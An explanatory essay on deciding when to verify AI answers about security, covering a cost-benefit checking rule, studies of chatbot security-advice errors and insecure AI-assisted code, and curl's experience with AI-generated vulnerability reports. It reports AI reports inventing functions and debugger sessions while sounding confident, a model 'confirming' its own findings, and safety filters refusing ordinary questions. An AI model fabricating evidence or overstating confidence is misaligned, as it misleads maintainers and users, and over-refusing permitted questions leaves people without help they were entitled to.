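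People probably respond to length and hedges in security advice as they do in other answers, since these responses don't seem to depend on the subject. The effect on decisions is harder to predict because some security mistakes do more harm than others. Refusing to pay a genuine courier fee delays a parcel, while paying a fake one can give a criminal the payer's card details.

Suppose he asks about 50 genuine messages and 50 fake ones, and the model is right about 40 of each. If it never hedges and he accepts 95% of its verdicts, he pays about 11.5 fake fees and refuses about 11.5 genuine ones. If it hedges every verdict and he accepts only 70%, he pays 19 fake fees, because he ignores many correct warnings.

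The model could instead state its warnings plainly and hedge only when it calls a message genuine. If he then accepts 70% of the "genuine" verdicts and 95% of the warnings, he pays about 9 fake fees and refuses about 21.5 genuine ones. His accuracy falls from 77% to 69.5%, so this wording would look like a failure in an experiment that measured only accuracy, even though he loses less money to criminals.

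## Deciding when to act on a security answer

A photographer who needs space on her laptop asks a model whether her photos will stay in her cloud account if she deletes them from the laptop. It answers, "Yes, your photos are safe in the cloud." Some services keep a separate backup, but others synchronise, so deleting a photo from the laptop also deletes it from the account. If hers synchronises and she deletes the photos, she will lose work that would cost $2,000 to replace. She can act on the answer now or check it first.

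### When a check pays for itself

A check is worth making when the loss it prevents on average is greater than its cost:

$$p \times L \times d > c$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the answer is wrong in a way that causes the loss, $L$ is the size of the loss, $d$ is the share of such errors that the check would catch, and $c$ is the cost of the check.

Reading the service's help page and testing one deletion would take the photographer half an hour, which she values at $20, and would catch 80% of errors. If the answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the check prevents an average loss of $0.10 \times 2{,}000 \times 0.8 = 160$ dollars, so she should make it. She also asks whether changing her account password will remove the photos, and the model answers, "No, your photos are safe in the cloud." If that answer has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, a $20 check would prevent an average loss of only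 $8, so she would do better to skip it.

The two answers are worded with equal confidence, so the wording doesn't help her decide which one to check. The cost is easier to see with 100 answers, each with $2,000 at stake. Ten have a 10% chance of being wrong, and 90 have a 0.5% chance.

| Answers checked | Cost of checking | Average remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $2,900 | $2,900 |
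| All 100 | $2,000 | $580 | $2,580 |
| Ten at random | $200 | $2,668 | $2,868 |
| The ten risky ones | $200 | $1,300 | $1,500 |

If all the answers sound alike, the best policy is to check every one, which costs $1,080 more in total than checking only the risky ones. Random hedges would hardly help, because a user who followed them would check ten random answers.

Nobody can tell the photographer the exact value of $p$, but she only needs to know whether it is above the break-even point, $c/(L \times d)$. That point is 1.25% with $2,000 at stake and would be 50% with $50 at stake. The size of the loss will therefore often determine whether to act, however sure the answer sounds.

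Published error rates are only a rough guide to $p$. Prakash and colleagues found inaccuracies in 39% of GPT-4's answers about antivirus software, 31% of those about authentication and 12% of those about updates. Many of these inaccuracies would not have harmed the user, so $p$ should usually be lower than these rates.

The rule also leaves out false alarms. If the check made her wrongly reject 5% of correct answers and buy an unneeded $100 drive each time, that would add about $4.50 to the average cost of the check. Timing also matters, because $d$ is zero once she has permanently deleted the photos.

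### What each check can detect

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Asking how sure the model is | Some guesses | Mistakes the model makes confidently |
| Asking again in a new conversation | Answers that vary | Mistakes the model repeats |
| Asking another model | Mistakes the two models don't share | Outdated advice that both have learned |
| Requesting sources | Invented pages, and claims that a page contradicts | Errors in the page itself |
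| Opening official documentation | Outdated or invented product details | Settings on the user's own device |
| Testing the result safely | What happens in the user's own account | Delayed effects, and anything the test doesn't cover |

The first three checks take a minute or two, but they may catch few errors. In Kim and colleagues' study of repeated security questions, looking for inconsistent answers would have exposed at most 5% of the questions on which Llama 4's answers were not good enough. If asking again caught 5% of the errors in the photographer's case, it would save her $10 on average. Asking again may be worth a minute of her time, but it can't replace the $160 check.

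Checking an answer with a second model helps only if that model makes different mistakes. Llama 3 and Gemini showed every pattern of error that Prakash and colleagues had found in GPT-4's answers. The researchers graded 304 answers from these two models, all to questions that GPT-4 had answered imperfectly, so the study doesn't show how often all three make errors on the same question.

A second check is useful only if it catches errors that the first one missed. Suppose the first check catches 80% of errors and finds nothing wrong with the photographer's answer. The chance of an error then falls from 10% to about 2.2%. A second check that caught 80% of the remaining errors would prevent an average loss of about $35, so it would still be worth paying $20 for.

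Prakash and colleagues advise users to ask for authoritative sources and to name the kind they want, such as a government agency. Users then have to read the cited page, because a link can work without supporting the claim beside it. Only five of the 123 web addresses in GPT-4's answers failed to open. For questions about a product, the researchers graded answers against the manufacturer's documentation, which users can also read. But that documentation can lag behind changes to the product, and the photographer's help page doesn't show which settings she chose two years ago.

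A safe test can sometimes show that an answer is wrong. Suppose a user has been told that deleting photos from her laptop will not remove them from an online photo service. She can delete one photo she doesn't need, then look for it on the service's website. If it is gone, the answer was wrong for her account, and she has lost nothing of value. If it is still there, the laptop may not have synchronised yet, so she should look again the next day. Some answers cannot be tested safely. Nobody should open a suspicious attachment or type a real password into a doubtful website to see what happens.

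### Warning signs in the answer itself

Prakash and colleagues also looked for signs of a poor answer that an ordinary user could notice. Of GPT-4's 900 answers, 153 were indirect. For example, when the researchers asked how to set up Okta Verify, a login app, the answer began with two sentences explaining what the app was. More than 58% of the indirect answers had errors in accuracy, thoroughness or relevance. Of the 15 answers with irrelevant content, more than 73% had another fault.

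These signs are weak. About 44% of the direct answers (332 of 747) were flawed too, so a user who checked only the indirect answers would find about 89 flawed ones and miss the rest. Indirectness has an AUROC of about 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Only 15 answers were irrelevant, so grading two of them differently would change the share that were flawed by 13 percentage points. The researchers call the support for both signs relatively low and leave it to others to confirm them.

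The signs may also disappear as models change, because a developer can train a model to answer more directly without making its answers more accurate. An answer that opens by praising the question may deserve a check, but directness isn't a reason to skip one.

### Programmers who trusted insecure code

Programmers can run a model's code to see whether it works, but working code may still be insecure. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) studied this risk in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* with 47 participants, mostly students. They randomly assigned 33 to use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model, and 14 to work without one. All participants could search the web while solving five programming tasks, and two researchers graded their solutions.

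| Task | Secure solutions with AI | Secure solutions without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one permitted folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in the language C | 21% | 14% |

In the database task, 36% of the participants with AI wrote code vulnerable to SQL injection, compared with 7% of those without it. In SQL injection, an attacker enters database commands where the program expects ordinary data.

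On every task, participants with AI rated their own code as more secure, on average, than the others rated theirs. Within the AI group, those who wrote insecure code trusted the assistant more than those who wrote secure code. On the folder task, their average trust ratings were 4.0 and 1.5 respectively. This doesn't prove that trust caused the mistakes, since people who knew the subject may have been both more sceptical and better at correcting the code. In the AI group, 87% of the secure solutions differed considerably from anything the assistant had produced.

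One participant received message-signing code that wouldn't run because a line was missing. The error message showed what to add. The participant then wrote some tests and submitted the code after it passed them. The code was still insecure. The tests only checked whether it could sign a message, so they would not have revealed a security flaw.

The samples were small, so 21% of the group without AI was only three people. When the researchers combined the tasks and adjusted for experience, the difference in security just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p = 0.056$). Codex is also long obsolete, so the percentages are weak evidence about current assistants. But a test that checks only whether code works would still miss a security flaw.

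### False reports at curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and it runs on billions of devices. From 2019, the project paid people who found security flaws in it. According to Xakep's *Bug bounty программа Curl закрывается из-за ИИ-слопа* (2026), it paid more than $90,000 for 81 flaws. But AI also made it easy to produce a report without finding anything. About 20% of all reports were AI-generated, and in 2025 only 5% of reports described a real vulnerability.

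The security team had seven members. Each report needed three or four reviewers, and the work took 30 minutes to three hours. At a rate of 5%, the team had to read 20 reports on average to find one real vulnerability. If every reviewer spent that long on each report, finding one would take 30 to 240 hours of work.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, explains what is wrong with one of the false reports in his talk slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The report attributed the flaw to a function that doesn't exist. It included output from a debugger, a tool for examining a running program, but the session was invented and the reported crash doesn't happen. Stenberg describes the tone of such reports as confident and overly polite.

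The maintainers tried several remedies. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reports that they added a question about AI use to the submission form, but people stopped admitting they had used it after three or four reports. Banning submitters failed because they could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. In January 2026, seven reports arrived within 16 hours, and by the middle of the month the team had dealt with more than 20, none of which described a real vulnerability. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of the month.

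Even then, using AI did not necessarily make a report bad. Tsai (2026), in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, quotes a Swedish news site reporting that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections.

### When the reports became accurate

In March 2026, curl returned to HackerOne, the reporting platform it had left when payments for reports ended. According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), false reports were no longer a problem. The team now received about one report a day, compared with one every 50 hours in 2025. According to Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop*, 15–16% of the reports were confirmed vulnerabilities and another 30% described ordinary bugs. Security.NL's *Curl patcht bij komende release recordaantal door AI gevonden kwetsbaarheden* reports that by May, halfway through one release cycle, the maintainers had fixed eleven AI-found vulnerabilities,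 which equalled their record for a whole release.

Stenberg gives most of the credit for the improvement to better tools. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, he points out that many other projects saw the same change, including some that don't use HackerOne. That makes better tools a more likely explanation than the end of payments, even though ending them removed the reward for sending in rubbish.

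Accurate reports created a different problem, because a plausible report may take hours or days to assess, whereas reviewers can dismiss an invented function quickly. In one week of October 2026, about ten arrived each day. From 26 October, the project required people to report low- or medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026) says in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that over 90% of recent submissions had quickly turned out to be below high severity. Attackers can also read public reports, but Willy Tarreau, who maintains the program HAProxy, argues that secrecy achieves little when anyone with the same widely available tools can find the flaw the next day.

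### Why a demonstration is worth more than confidence

A model can add "I am certain" to a false report as easily as to a true one. A reproducer, which is a small program or set of steps that triggers the problem, is better evidence because maintainers can run it themselves. If it doesn't cause the crash the report describes, they can disregard how confident the report sounds.

Some invented numbers show how much this can be worth. Of 2,000 reports, 100 describe real flaws. Confident wording appears in 95% of the real ones and 90% of the false ones, while 90% of the real ones and 2% of the false ones come with a reproducer that works:

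| Evidence | Real reports with it | False reports with it | Chance that such a report is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident wording | 95 | 1,710 | 5% |
| Working reproducer | 90 | 38 | 70% |

Confident wording does not change the 5% chance that a report is true. A reproducer is better evidence only if false reports rarely include one, which depends on what the report claims. A crash on the maintainer's own computer is strong evidence of a bug, but much weaker evidence of a vulnerability, which is a bug that an attacker could exploit.

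Producing reproducers used to be one of the hardest parts of reporting a flaw. It now takes "just a prompt or two", according to Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*. Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which searches open-source projects for flaws, sends them along with its findings and often adds a suggested repair. In November 2026 it sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

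| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but only 5 (11%) were vulnerabilities, and the other 36 were bugs. The maintainers had recently raised their requirements for low-severity vulnerabilities, so they might have accepted more of the 36 as vulnerabilities a year earlier. One finding was completely wrong, and its suggested change would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

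An earlier scan shows the same split without relying on that stricter standard. In May, curl received a report from Anthropic's Mythos model listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) was amused by the word because the model had confirmed them by itself. After several hours, his team accepted one as a vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were limitations that curl's documentation already describes, according to @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開 性能をどう評価？* (2026). The report also listed about 20 ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

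Validation therefore still takes several steps, and only some of them are easy to automate:

1. Run the reproducer and see whether the problem occurs.
2. Compare the behaviour with the documentation, in case it is intended.
3. Work out whether an attacker could trigger it, and what harm that would do.
4. Examine the suggested repair, then run the reproducer again.

Software can do the first step and repeat the test in the fourth. The third step depends on how people use the program, and Stenberg says that AI is still bad at distinguishing bugs from vulnerabilities, and that human reporters are bad at it too.

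Repeated reports can't replace these steps. People who run the same tool on the same code may report the same supposed flaw several days in a row, and the maintainers learn nothing new from the later reports.

### Everyday advice without a demonstration

Most everyday security answers can't come with a reproducer. No program can show that a caller works for the bank, or that an abusive partner won't notice when spyware disappears. Developers can still test parts of an answer before the user sees it. Software could open every link, compare email addresses with a company's official contact page, and try out menu instructions on the current version of a product. These checks would have caught GPT-4's five dead links and probably its six invalid email addresses. Each test would support only a narrow claim, as a reproducer does.

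Where testing isn't practical, Prakash and colleagues suggest that models rely more on official sources, particularly for step-by-step instructions and contact details. They also want models to confirm what a user means before giving a non-answer. Ten answers didn't address the question at all. Overactive safety filters seem to have caused seven of these failures. In another, the researchers asked, "Can you write your login credentials down, really?", and GPT-4 replied that as an AI it had no credentials. The researchers haven't tested whether their suggestions would solve these problems.

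A developer can also use the checking rule without knowing how likely an answer is to be wrong. The model can tell from the photographer's question that she is about to delete something, and from other questions that someone is about to send money or read out a login code. It could then help prevent the possible loss, however confident it is in its answer: "That depends on whether your service synchronises. Copy the photos to an external drive first. Then delete one you don't need and check tomorrow whether it's still in your account."

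This answer gives her a test that suits her own account and reduces what she stands to lose. With a copy on the drive, she would spend an hour restoring files after a mistake instead of losing $2,000 of work.
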